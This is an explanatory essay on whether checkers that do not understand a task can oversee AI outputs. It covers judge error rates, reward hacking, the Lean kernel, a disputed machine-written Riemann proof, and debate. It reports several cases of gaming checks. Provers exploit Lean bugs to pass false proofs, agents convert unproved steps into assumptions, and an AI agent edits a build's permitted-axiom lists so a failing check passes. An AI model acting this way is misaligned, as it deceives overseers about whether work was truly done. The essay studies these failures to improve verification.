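# Can a rule-following checker that does not understand the task reliably oversee AI outputs?

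## What it means to check an answer without understanding it

Overseeing an AI system largely means deciding which of its outputs to accept. People cannot read everything these systems write, and in some fields few people could judge it if they did. So developers give the decision to a checker, which may be a program that applies fixed rules, a language model that grades against a list of criteria, or a person who follows a procedure. Many of these checkers could not have produced the outputs they judge. The reliability of their verdicts is a practical question in AI safety because developers already rely on such verdicts to train and test AI systems.

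John Searle's (1980) Chinese room is the best-known example of someone applying rules without understanding their subject. Searle, who reads no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and clear rules in English for which characters to hand back in response to which. He can tell the characters apart only by their shapes. To people outside, the batches are a story and questions about it, and his replies look just like a native speaker's. Searle used the example to draw a conclusion about whether computers have minds, but it can also be adapted to checking. Suppose the slips that come under the door carry finished answers in Chinese, and the rules end with an instruction to stamp each slip or throw it away. The occupant can now pass and fail answers without understanding them, and the quality of the verdicts depends on the rules and on how carefully the occupant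 follows them.

### Two senses of "without understanding"

The occupant of the room could not write an answer in Chinese and does not know what the rules are for, since nobody has explained that the shapes are answers to anything. Real checkers often have only one of these limitations. A mathematics teacher who could never have solved an Olympiad problem may still know exactly what its marking scheme should reward. A clerk may be able to do every sum on a tax form without knowing why the form asks for them.

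Researchers measure how well a checker can do a task by giving it the task. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and also judge solutions to them. Each model made 64 attempts at each of some 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and its solve rate was the share of attempts that ended in the right answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report similar figures for the judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, the judge Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the puzzles on its own, while the model whose answers it had to judge solved 62.5%. On programming problems, the judges solved between 52% and 65%. Being unable to do the task is therefore a matter of degree, and in most experiments it means that the checker succeeds less often than the producer,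 the AI system whose outputs it checks.

The solve rate is a convenient but loose predictor of checking ability. Zhou and colleagues found a roughly linear relation between the two on problems of medium difficulty. On easy problems, extra solving ability made little difference to the quality of the verdicts, and on hard problems the relation was not linear.

Measuring a checker's solve rate requires only an answer key. To test whether it understands a rule's purpose, an experimenter has to decide what the purpose is and then write cases in which the wording and the purpose give different verdicts. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) took such cases from experimental work on law. In one, a restaurant forbids dogs to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. A guest with a well-behaved service dog breaks the wording of the rule but not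 its purpose, while a guest with a squawking parrot violates the purpose but not the wording. In the first experiment, 115 people and four language models judged whether the rule had been broken in cases like these. Wording and purpose both influenced the verdicts of the people and of every model, even on scenarios that the researchers had written after the models' training data ended. This is encouraging, but the scenarios state the purpose outright, and a checker given only the rule would have to infer it.

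A cruder test reverses the rule and checks whether the verdict changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on a small judge model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which marked answers in medical conversations against one criterion at a time. Reversing the criterion while keeping the answer fixed changed the verdict in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. Keeping the criterion fixed and replacing an answer written to satisfy it with one written to violate it changed the verdict in 37.7% of cases. Another language model wrote the reversals, so some may be faulty despite a manual check. Even so, a judge that responds this rarely is barely applying its rule much of the time, which is a more basic problem than not understanding the rule's purpose. A perfect score would not establish understanding either, because Searle's occupant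 would also reverse every verdict if given a reversed rule book.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one, so it can make sense to use a checker that cannot do the task itself. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* illustrates this with a housing problem. A university has 400 students who want rooms but only 100 places, and the Dean has supplied a list of pairs who must not both get in. The number of ways to choose 100 students out of 400 is 97 digits long, so finding an acceptable group by trial and error is hopeless. Checking a group that a colleague proposes is tedious but feasible, because 100 students make only 4,950 pairs. A clerk can look up each pair on the Dean's list without knowing how the colleague found the group or why the Dean considers any two students incompatible.

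Something similar holds for facts. *The Future of Facts (2026)* compares answering a question to remembering a name, and checking an answer to picking the name from a list. A language model that checks a claim has to choose between a few words such as "true" and "false", while one that answers has to compose a whole sequence, and each additional word is another chance to go wrong.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that checking an answer may no longer be easier than producing one when a question has many right answers. The producer needs to find only one, possibly an easy one, but the checker must judge any answer submitted, including borderline cases. For example, someone asked for two networks that differ in structure can draw one with three links and one with four, but a checker given two large networks with the same number of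 links may have to work hard to decide whether their structures differ.

Measurements on language models also show an advantage for checking over solving, though a smaller one than first appears. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had three of that year's leading models write step-by-step solutions to Olympiad-level problems and employed mathematicians to mark every step. Each model then marked its own steps. On nearly all problems, the models agreed with the mathematicians on a larger share of steps than they had got right. But a model that marked every step as correct would agree with the mathematicians on exactly the steps it had got right, so it would match its own solve rate without checking anything. Only agreement above that rate is evidence of checking. This matters because Pandit and colleagues found that weaker checkers did mark almost every step as correct, whether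 it was right or wrong.

### The parts of the arrangement and how it fails

The dormitory example includes most of the roles that appear in later cases. The Dean is the author of the rule, the colleague is the producer and the clerk is the checker. Some arrangements add a critic, who examines the output and reports flaws to the checker. In the housing office, a critic would name two students and claim that the pair is on the Dean's list, so the clerk would have to look up only one pair instead of 4,950. If the critic finds nothing, how much the clerk learns depends on how diligently the critic searched.

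Much of the judgment in a rule-following checker's verdict comes from whoever wrote the rules. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) argues this for examinations, where the marking scheme records someone's earlier decisions about what a good answer contains. With the scheme, small and cheap models gave the same scores as expensive ones. Without it, their scores rose and the judges agreed less with each other.

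The clerk can fail by misapplying the rule, such as by overlooking a pair on page three. The clerk can also apply the rule flawlessly and still approve a bad group, because the Dean forgot to list two students who cannot stand each other. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make the same distinction for rubrics, the weighted lists of criteria that some developers use to score answers in training. They call misapplication "verifier failure". In a common form, a criterion requires two things and the checker accepts an answer that meets only one. They call cases where the criteria themselves favour worse answers "rubric-design limitations". To tell the two apart, they first give the same rubric to stronger judges, whose disagreements with the original checker expose misapplied criteria. They then ask strong judges to compare the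 answers without a rubric.

A working program rarely misapplies its rule, so its errors mostly come from the rule itself. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies, mention a program that compares a mathematical answer with the key character by character and may therefore reject "0.5" where the key has "1/2". The program follows its rule, but the rule tests spelling when the task is to test value. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of widely used checking software accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of mathematically identical rewrites of the right answer. Even a proof checker certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so someone else has to check that the statement is the intended one.

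A stronger or more careful checker fixes mistakes in applying a rule, but it doesn't fix a bad rule. Not knowing the rule's purpose starts to matter here. A clerk who knows that the Dean wants quiet corridors might query the missing pair, but would have no reason to if he had only the list.

### Counting the errors

A false positive is a wrong output that the checker accepts, and a false negative is a right output that it rejects. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines the false positive rate as the share of all wrong outputs that the checker accepts. The false negative rate is the share of all right outputs that it rejects.

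Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right. A checker accepts 95% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, so its false negative rate is 5% and its false positive rate is 30%. It accepts 665 right answers and 90 wrong ones, so 88% of the answers it accepts are right. The other 12% is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. If the AI system learns to write wrong answers that the checker accepts 90% of the time, and the checker still accepts 95% of the right ones, then it accepts 270 wrong answers and only 71% of the answers it accepts are right.

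| | Right answers accepted (of 700) | Wrong answers accepted (of 300) | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Checker at first | 665 | 90 | 88% |
| Same checker after the producer adapts | 665 | 270 | 71% |

The checker has applied the same rule throughout, but it is now barely better than no check. Of the 65 answers it still rejects, 35 are right.

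A checker's error rates therefore depend on the producer and the problems it is tested on. Zhou and colleagues found that checkers catch fewer of the errors made by stronger producers, even when those producers were not trained against the checker. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker without an answer key that caught 68% of a weak producer's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong one's. The same checker rejected 49% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Error rates measured on last year's producer, or on easier problems, may therefore be of very little use in predicting how often the checker errs now.

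### Measuring, filtering and training

How much damage these errors do depends on the use that people make of the verdicts. The mildest use is measurement. Someone who wants to know how often the AI system in the example is right sees 755 acceptances out of 1,000, which overstates the true figure of 700. Known error rates make this easy to repair: subtract the false positive rate from the acceptance rate and divide by one minus both error rates,

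(0.755 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.05) = 0.70.

The correction works only while the rates stay the same. After the producer adapts, the checker accepts 935 answers, and the same calculation with the old rates gives 98%, although the true figure is still 70%.

Each verdict matters more in filtering, because wrong answers that the checker accepts go on to a user or a further process, and correct answers that it rejects are wasted. Zhou and colleagues drew 64 answers to each problem and kept those that a checker model passed. This closed about three quarters of the performance gap between a smaller and a larger model of the same family. When the model producing the answers was already strong, filtering added little, whether the checker was strong or weak.

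The most demanding use of a checker is as a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, the checker scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The procedure uses only the score, so if some feature gets wrong answers accepted, it becomes more common over many rounds of training. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises without any improvement in what its designers meant it to measure, whether or not the model intends to deceive.

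Under this pressure, the pattern of a checker's errors can matter more than their number. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which researchers randomly reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. A model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, about four points short of the result without the reversals. In a separate experiment on arithmetic, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", and the share of problems solved fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A model can learn to trigger an error tied to a particular word, which it cannot do with random errors. Random errors can still do harm, however, and another model of similar size collapsed when the rewards on 30% of questions were reversed.

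Good results on a fixed set of answers don't guarantee that a checker will work reliably as a reward in training. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), researchers trained a model using a small checker model that had done well on such a set. At each stage, they compared the checker's scores with scores from a separate model, GPT-4o. Towards the end, the scores GPT-4o gave dropped steeply and the training collapsed.

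In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) recorded something close to the worked example. Wang trained small models on school mathematics problems, using another model as the judge. The judge saw the problem and the solution but no answer key. In one pairing, the judge was twice the size of the producer, which had 1.5 billion parameters. The judge's false positive rate rose from 36% before training to 78% late in training. On problems outside the training set, the share of the producer's answers that the judge accepted rose from 69% to 90%, while the share that was right moved from 61% to 59%. When Wang used the answer key as the reward instead, the same recipe raised accuracy by about five points. A larger judge did better, but its false positive rate still rose from 22% to 54%. It too accepted a fluent solution that was correct up to the last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8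 and 28 as 31 instead of 41. These models are very small by the standards of 2026, and the speed and depth of the effect may well differ in large ones.

False negatives usually get less attention than false positives. The standard reason, given by Elasky and colleagues, is that accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is fine, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. That holds if the rejections are scattered but fails if they cluster, as Yue and Vance (2026) found in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. They trained models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know", which earned half the reward of an accepted answer. To teach caution, they made the judge strict. The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states that the model answered correctly, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. The judge gave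 Rome a 0.96 probability of being the right answer for the Roman Republic, so it was hardly ignorant of the subject, but its cut-off was 0.98.

After training, one model answered "I don't know" to questions about 98% of the former-state capitals it had previously gotten right, though none of these questions had appeared in training. It could still produce the answers, and got 94% of the refused capitals right when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know". With random rejections that made it abstain equally often, the model lost only half of these capitals. Strictness therefore explains part of the loss, and the judge's particular tendency to reject answers about former states explains the rest. The model's overall accuracy and abstention rate alone would not have revealed this loss.

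## The Lean proof checker and the machine-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians have some of the strictest checkers of this kind. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its kernel is a small program that accepts or rejects each proof by applying fixed rules. The kernel could not find an interesting proof itself, and it has no information about numbers or shapes beyond the definitions that users supply. In November 2026 it accepted a machine-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859, though the proof came without an explanation.

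### How the kernel checks a proof

Every object in Lean has a type. The number 3 has the type of natural numbers, and a variable ρ might have the type of real numbers. Statements are types too. "ρ < 1" is a type, and an object of that type is a proof that ρ is less than 1. A proof is therefore an expression, called a term, and Lean checks it by working out the term's type and comparing that type with the statement.

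Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026), in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, use an example small enough to follow completely: if ρ < 1, then 0 < 1 − ρ. The statement supplies a real number ρ and a proof h of type "ρ < 1", and it demands a term of type "0 < 1 − ρ". Mathlib, the library of definitions and theorems that Lean users share, contains a theorem called sub_pos, according to which 0 < a − b holds exactly when b < a. Read from right to left, this theorem works like a function that takes a proof of "b < a" and returns a proof of "0 < a − b". The proof applies the function to h, with a set to 1 and b set to ρ. The kernel can check it in four steps:

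1. With these values, sub_pos requires an input of type "ρ < 1".
2. The input is h, which has the type "ρ < 1".
3. The output therefore has the type "0 < 1 − ρ".
4. The statement demands that same type, so the kernel accepts the proof.

If the proof had swapped 1 and ρ, sub_pos would have required an input of type "1 < ρ", and the kernel would have rejected h. This check does not depend on what "less than" means. The kernel compares symbols by their shape, like the occupant of Searle's room. It can also unfold definitions and calculate, so it accepts "5 = 2 + 3" after reducing both sides to the same number.

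People seldom write terms by hand. They use tactics, which are programs that search for a term. The tactic linarith proves the example above in one step. A tactic may contain bugs, and an AI system that calls it may be guessing, but the kernel checks the resulting term. As Mejari and colleagues point out, the user therefore need not trust the author of the proof, human or machine. The user does have to trust the kernel and check that the formal statement expresses the intended claim.

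Length does not help an error get past the kernel either. A long proof consists of many steps like the one above, and the kernel applies the same rules to every step and rejects the proof if even one does not fit. The judge in Wang's experiment, by contrast, accepted a fluent solution that went wrong only in its last line. Longer proofs take more time and memory to check, but the kernel stays the same size, so programmers can inspect it closely and write independent versions to compare with it.

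Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in September 2026, shows how large a machine-written proof Lean can check. AI agents wrote 13 million lines in eleven days. According to Anthropic, people wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who holds a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, compiled the code himself.

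Checking in this much detail also catches errors that experts miss. Mejari and colleagues formalised a lemma from a standard engineering textbook and found that one step, which swaps the order of an infinite double sum, needs a condition the book omits. The lemma holds with probability one, but not for every possible sequence of noise. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents translated a hundred-page proof from quantum complexity theory into Lean. The published theorem requires a number k to be at least md, but a later step works only if k is at least 400md. A human referee can overlook such a gap, but Lean rejects the step that depends on it.

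The people who use the kernel don't need to fully understand the proof either. Peter Scholze, a Fields Medallist, had "small lingering doubts" about one of his own theorems. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin verified it in Lean with only minor corrections, "without fully understanding the proof".

### 175,187 files and no paper

The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number and returns another, and the positions of its zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. It has zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call trivial. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the remaining zeros have real part 1/2.

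On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an archive of 175,187 machine-written Lean files whose main theorem is named riemannHypothesis. It came without a paper, so anyone who wanted to follow the mathematics had to read the code. But anyone with a large enough computer could check whether the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis and whether Lean's kernel accepted the proof without extra assumptions.

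Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, did this by building the archive from source. The build took 52 hours on a 20-core machine, including a restart after 19 hours to double the memory, and finished without an error. Schiller then had Lean print the statement. It was Mathlib's own, and the archive had not redefined the hypothesis or the zeta function. The project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) wrote the statement well over a year before the archive appeared, so the producer of the proof had no say in what would count as success. Schiller also wrote the statement out in full under a new name and derived it from the archive's theorem, and Lean accepted the derivation.

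Lean accepts axioms without proof, so anyone could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis by declaring it an axiom. To guard against this, Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. The archive's main theorem depends only on the three standard axioms used throughout Mathlib. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, another allows a choice from any non-empty collection, and the third is a rule for treating equivalent objects as equal. Schiller also searched the files for 16 words associated with bypassing the kernel, read each match and found no theorem that had skipped the check.

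Schiller reports that others ran stronger checks. Lean's developers and the Mathlib Initiative put an exported copy of the proof through Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers. Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, replayed all 175,187 modules through the kernel. Rubinstein also ran a separate kernel, nanoda, over 1,484,729 declarations, and it found no type errors.

The archive contains proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of the corresponding result for a larger family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. The dispute that followed is about what the steps of the proof mean.

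### Does a trivial step spoil a proof?

J. L. Nielsen attacked the proof in a manuscript dated the day of the proof's release, and Schiller replied. Reading the code down from the main theorem, Nielsen found a condition called anyGeometry. The archive defines it as True, the statement that always holds, although the name suggests a geometric requirement. The archive also contains a version with real content, geoOf, but the proof does not use it. Nielsen also found an empty geometric model and equations that hold because the archive defines one side as a copy of the other.

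Nielsen concluded that the archive certifies only a tautology, that the Riemann hypothesis equals itself. The kernel accepted the proof, but according to Nielsen it "checked how the term was assembled, not that the argument holds".

Schiller replies that in a formal proof these are the same thing, because the typing rules are the rules of deduction. For example, suppose a certificate for a number n has two entries, a proof of True and a proof that n = 2 + 3. Someone fills in a certificate for 5 and uses it to prove that 5 = 2 + 3. The first entry is worthless, but that doesn't weaken the second, which is the one that proves the conclusion.

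Defining a quantity to suit the argument is also harmless. To show that 2xy ≤ x² + y², let H = (x² + y²)/2. Then xy ≤ H because (x − y)² is never negative, and H ≤ (x² + y²)/2 because H is defined as that expression. Together these give xy ≤ (x² + y²)/2, and doubling both sides finishes the proof. The second inequality is as trivial as the equations Nielsen lists, but the proof is valid.

An empty condition can ruin a theorem if it is an impossible premise of the final statement. When P can never be true, "if P, then Q" holds for every Q, so proving it establishes nothing about Q. But the statement of the Riemann hypothesis has no such geometric premise, and Nielsen's condition is always true, so even with that condition as a premise, "if P, then Q" would amount to Q.

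The project by Lu and colleagues shows how a later step in a proof can expose an empty lemma. One of their lemmas was supposed to produce certain operators close to a given measurement. An early version instead produced an operator on an unrelated one-dimensional space, and the kernel accepted it because the formal statement no longer mentioned closeness. The next stage of the proof needed that closeness, so the agents had to restore the statement and prove it properly.

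Schiller also traced the disputed condition through the compiled proof. The main theorem depends, directly or indirectly, on 1,478,219 definitions, theorems and other items. The trivial condition is among them and geoOf is not, as Nielsen had found. The archive creates its proof of True once and reads it in two places, both times only to pack that proof into a new certificate. Schiller found no step that extracts information from it. The search did not cover the empty model or the copied equations, and Schiller did not try rebuilding the archive without the condition.

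Nielsen therefore describes the condition accurately, but the conclusion doesn't follow. To overturn the proof, a critic would have to find a wrong statement, a hidden assumption or a failure in the checking, and the trivial condition is none of these. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026), a scheme for grading Lean proofs, uses the same principle. Once the kernel has accepted a complete proof, an auditor reads the final statement and the definitions behind it, and can ignore the helper theorems, however odd they are.

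The objection is reasonable as a complaint about explanation, because a condition that is always true cannot show anyone why the zeros lie on the line. The mathematics responsible must be somewhere among the 1.48 million items, but Schiller has not located it. Schiller's paper rebuts one objection but does not certify the whole proof, and it describes the archive's status as "accepted by the Lean 4.33.1 kernel, not understood". Buzzard told The Next Web that we learn nothing about mathematics from the machine-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

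### When the formal statement is wrong

The Riemann hypothesis takes one line to state in Lean, and specialists had written that line carefully. Most formal statements get less attention. Researchers use benchmarks to measure how well AI systems prove theorems, and each benchmark problem pairs an ordinary mathematical question with a Lean statement. The kernel checks every proof, but it doesn't check whether the Lean statement matches the question, so the scores can still be misleading.

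In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five widely used benchmarks and their forks, 13 variants in all. They wrote programs to search for statements likely to contain errors. Many of the potential errors arise because Lean gives every calculation an answer. In the natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. When a statement contains a subtraction, the program tries to prove that the result cannot fall below zero, and reports a finding if it cannot prove this.

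The audit produced 4,833 findings, 398 of which came with a certificate that a machine can check, such as a counterexample to the statement or a proof that its premises contradict each other. These totals are not error rates, because the variants overlap and many warnings are false alarms. On the ProverBench benchmark, a language model dismissed 150 of 427 warnings when it reviewed them. Half of the 398 certified faults were axioms in ProverBench, which a prover could cite instead of proving anything.

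One faulty statement came from a 1991 competition. Contestants had to show that if the midpoint between every two of 997 points in a plane is coloured red, there are at least 1,991 red points. The Lean version left out the requirement that the points be distinct. If all 997 are in the same place, there is only one red point, so the formal statement is false and failing to prove it is not an error by the prover.

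Omissions can also make a problem trivial. An algebra exercise asks for a proof that any group with 312 elements has a particular kind of subgroup for some prime number p that divides 312. The Lean version omitted the requirement that p be prime, so a proof could use p = 1.

A third statement had premises that nothing could satisfy. It concerned an endless repeating sequence of two letters whose shortest period is N, meaning that shifting the sequence by N places leaves it unchanged and no smaller shift does. The translator wrote that no number smaller than N is a period. In Lean the natural numbers start at 0, and shifting a sequence by 0 places always leaves it unchanged, so 0 is a period of every sequence. A model derived a contradiction from the premises in a few lines and used it to prove the theorem without solving the intended problem. The kernel correctly accepted the proof, since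 anything follows from a contradiction. The benchmark's maintainers have since corrected the statement.

Some of these faults lower scores and others raise them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with certified faults and corrected them by hand. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals. After the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two. On another benchmark, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the scores. A benchmark can contain both kinds of fault, so a plausible total score is not evidence that its statements are sound.

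Formal versions of open research problems have the same weakness. An AI system called Aristotle, working on its own, solved number 124 in a database of hundreds of questions left by Paul Erdős. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount that the formal version was weaker than the question Erdős had intended, and that nobody had noticed until the system found a trivial proof.

Statements can also change while a proof is being written. Lu and colleagues at first measured progress by counting placeholders, the gaps that an agent marks with the word "sorry". By 29 April 2026 only one was left, yet 114 of the project's 283 target statements were still not fully formalised. Agents had sometimes turned a missing step into an assumption, which removes the placeholder without proving the step. The kernel had made no mistake, but the placeholder count no longer measured how much remained to prove. When the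 researchers had the intended statements restored, the count rose to ten.

Someone who understands the mathematics has to compare each formal statement with the original. Language models can help, but they make mistakes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested several on 92 problems with known faults, checking each for six kinds of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning found 87% of the errors, but only 30% of the errors it reported were real. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test of newer models. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged that a result had been formalised, it was wrong 17.9% of the time because the formal statement was too weak. GPT-6 Sol never made this mistake, but it recognised only 52.4% of the results that had been formalised.

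### Proofs that get around the kernel

The kernel can only check what reaches it. Lean versions before 4.20.0 had a bug in a tactic called `apply?`, which searches the library for a useful theorem. When it found none, it could leave a placeholder in the proof. Lean would normally warn the user about this, but if the proof also contained a certain other error, Lean stopped before sending the theorem to the kernel and printed no warning, so the proof appeared to have succeeded. Ammanamanchi and colleagues identify at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI prover, that depended on this bug. They expect provers trained by reinforcement learning to exploit any such loophole that raises their reward.

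*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, presents a few lines of Lean that appear to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. For speed, Lean lets a proof run a calculation as ordinary compiled code and accept the answer without checking it. The compiled version of one function, which extracts part of a text, did not match the function's logical definition. For a request for a single character at an extremely distant position, the definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original text. The proof used both answers to conclude that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and derived Fermat's theorem from that contradiction. Lean's editor showed the blue marks that normally mean a theorem is proved.

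The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, which the Riemann archive uses. It doesn't affect the archive, because a calculation taken on trust would show up as an extra axiom, and Schiller found only the three standard ones.

Reading the list of axioms would have exposed the false proof of Fermat's theorem at once, but a program usually does the reading, and someone can change the program. Lu and colleagues' build compared the axioms behind each important theorem with lists of permitted ones. On 20 May 2026 this check failed because one theorem still relied on a lemma that had a placeholder instead of a proof. An AI agent assigned to repair the build added the placeholder to the permitted lists to make the check pass. An audit detected the change 14 minutes later. The project restored the lists and proved the lemma, and the altered check never reached the main version of the library.

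It was the only recorded case of its kind in the project. The kernel made no error; the agent had changed the standard for judging the proof instead of the proof itself. The project's automated reviewers read their instructions from a protected copy of the code so that an agent can't rewrite the criteria for judging its own work.

### Checking against a trusted statement

Lean's developers recommend different checks depending on how much the user trusts the proof's author. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, along with deliberate attempts to cheat. Each check in the table also rules out the problems that the checks above it rule out.

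| Check | What it does | What it newly rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Blue marks in the editor | Show that the kernel accepted a proof of the theorem | Gaps in this proof and honest bugs in tactics |
| List of axioms | Names every axiom behind the theorem | Gaps in earlier theorems and added assumptions |
| lean4checker | Replays the stored proofs through the kernel | Theorems inserted without a kernel check |
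| comparator | Compares the proof with a trusted statement, using several kernels if asked | Altered statements, malicious code and bugs in a single kernel |

To use comparator, someone trustworthy first writes a challenge file containing the statement and a placeholder for the proof. The producer submits a separate file with the same statement and a proof. Comparator builds the submission in a sealed-off environment, so that hostile code cannot tamper with the rest of the machine, and exports the finished proof for checking outside that environment. It then tests whether the two statements match exactly, including every definition they rely on, and whether the proof uses only permitted axioms. In its strictest mode, it runs several kernels written by different people and requires all of them to accept the proof, so an error in one kernel matters only if the others share it.

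This arrangement would catch most of the tricks above. If an agent weakens a theorem, the statement no longer matches the challenge file, and calculations taken on trust introduce a forbidden axiom. But the arrangement can't help if the challenge file is wrong. Comparator would have accepted the proof about repeating sequences, because the contradictory premises were in the official statement.

Lean's developers and the Mathlib Initiative report that the Riemann proof passed when they ran comparator on it with a challenge file that imports only Mathlib. Nielsen's manuscript discusses a run under a different version of Lean, in which comparator rejected the proof. Schiller did not investigate that run, but notes that a rejection can result from incompatible versions or a lack of memory as well as from a faulty proof.

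According to the Lean Language Reference, even after these checks users must still trust Lean's logic, comparator and its sealed environment, the person who wrote the challenge file, and that no error is common to every kernel. Independent kernels reduce the risk of a software error, but they all receive the same statement, so adding more of them won't catch a bad translation.

Even when a Lean statement is faithful, its proof may establish less than people claim. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish the proposition in Lean from the theorem in the written paper, and both from the achievement the producer advertises. Mickus and Petkevičius found such a gap when they audited ten projects on faster multiplication. A website marked five of them "Proved", but two of those five had established only special cases with fixed numbers.

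Human readers also make mistakes that a kernel would not. One early review of OpenAI's proofs reported an error in a formula about probabilities. The reviewer had worked from text that software extracted from a PDF, and the software had dropped the bar over one symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. Sienicki and Sienicki record that the objection was withdrawn once someone looked at the original page.

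How much a person still has to read depends on the theorem. For the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematician has to read one line and the library's definition of the zeta function. The theorem that Lu and colleagues formalised depends on many more definitions, most of them new to Lean. They exported the statement and everything it refers to into a single file, and a co-author of the original paper helped them check the definitions down to Lean's most basic terms.

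## A judge who checks one step of a long argument

Lean's kernel can check every step of a proof because the proof is in a formal language and a computer does the checking. A person judging a long argument in ordinary language has neither advantage. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue against each other until their disagreement narrows to a point small enough for the person to settle. The judge rules on that point without having to follow the rest of the argument.

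### The debate game

In the simplest version, two debaters see the same question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks the debater who made the most useful true statement. Only one debater can win, and training adjusts both to win more often. After training, the system can answer questions directly, without a debate.

Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. If Alice can't answer that, Bob wins, and the judge never has to compare beaches or temperatures. Many things matter to the choice, but each debater raises only the one that answers the previous point, and a debater who changes the subject loses.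 Similarly, a novice at the board game Go can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but can count the score at the end of a game between two strong players.

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

### Ten halvings of a ledger

Suppose Alice claims that the 1,024 entries in a ledger add up to £48,810, and Bob disputes it. The true total is £48,210, but the judge doesn't know that and has no time to add up the entries.

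The judge asks Alice for the total of each half. She gives £24,000 for lines 1 to 512 and £24,810 for lines 513 to 1,024. The judge checks that the two figures add up to £48,810, and Alice would lose at once if they didn't. Because they do, at least one of the half-totals must be false if the grand total is false. Bob has added up the ledger himself and knows that the second half comes to £24,210, so he disputes Alice's figure for that half. Alice then has to split the second half, and the process repeats.

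| Halvings so far | Lines in dispute | Alice's total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,024 | £48,810 | £48,210 |
| 1 | 513 to 1,024 | £24,810 | £24,210 |
| 2 | 769 to 1,024 | £12,730 | £12,130 |
| 9 | 777 to 778 | £793 | £193 |
| 10 | 777 | £741 | £141 |

After ten halvings only line 777 is left. The judge looks it up, finds £141, and Alice loses. She could have spread the extra £600 over many lines, or overstated one half and understated the other, but however she splits a false total, at least one part is false. If her total had been right, she could have given true subtotals at every step, and Bob would have had nothing false to point to.

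The judge has done ten additions and looked up one entry. A ledger with a million lines would take 20 additions, and one with a billion would take 30. The judge doesn't need to know what the ledger is for, but does need to see the real page. As Irving and colleagues point out, debaters can't usefully argue about how a coin landed if nobody shows the coin.

### How far halving can reach

Halving works for many problems besides sums. Computer scientists classify problems by the resources needed to solve them. A program runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that such a program can answer by itself. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which such a program can check a "yes" once someone supplies the evidence, as the clerk in the housing office can check a proposed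 group of students.

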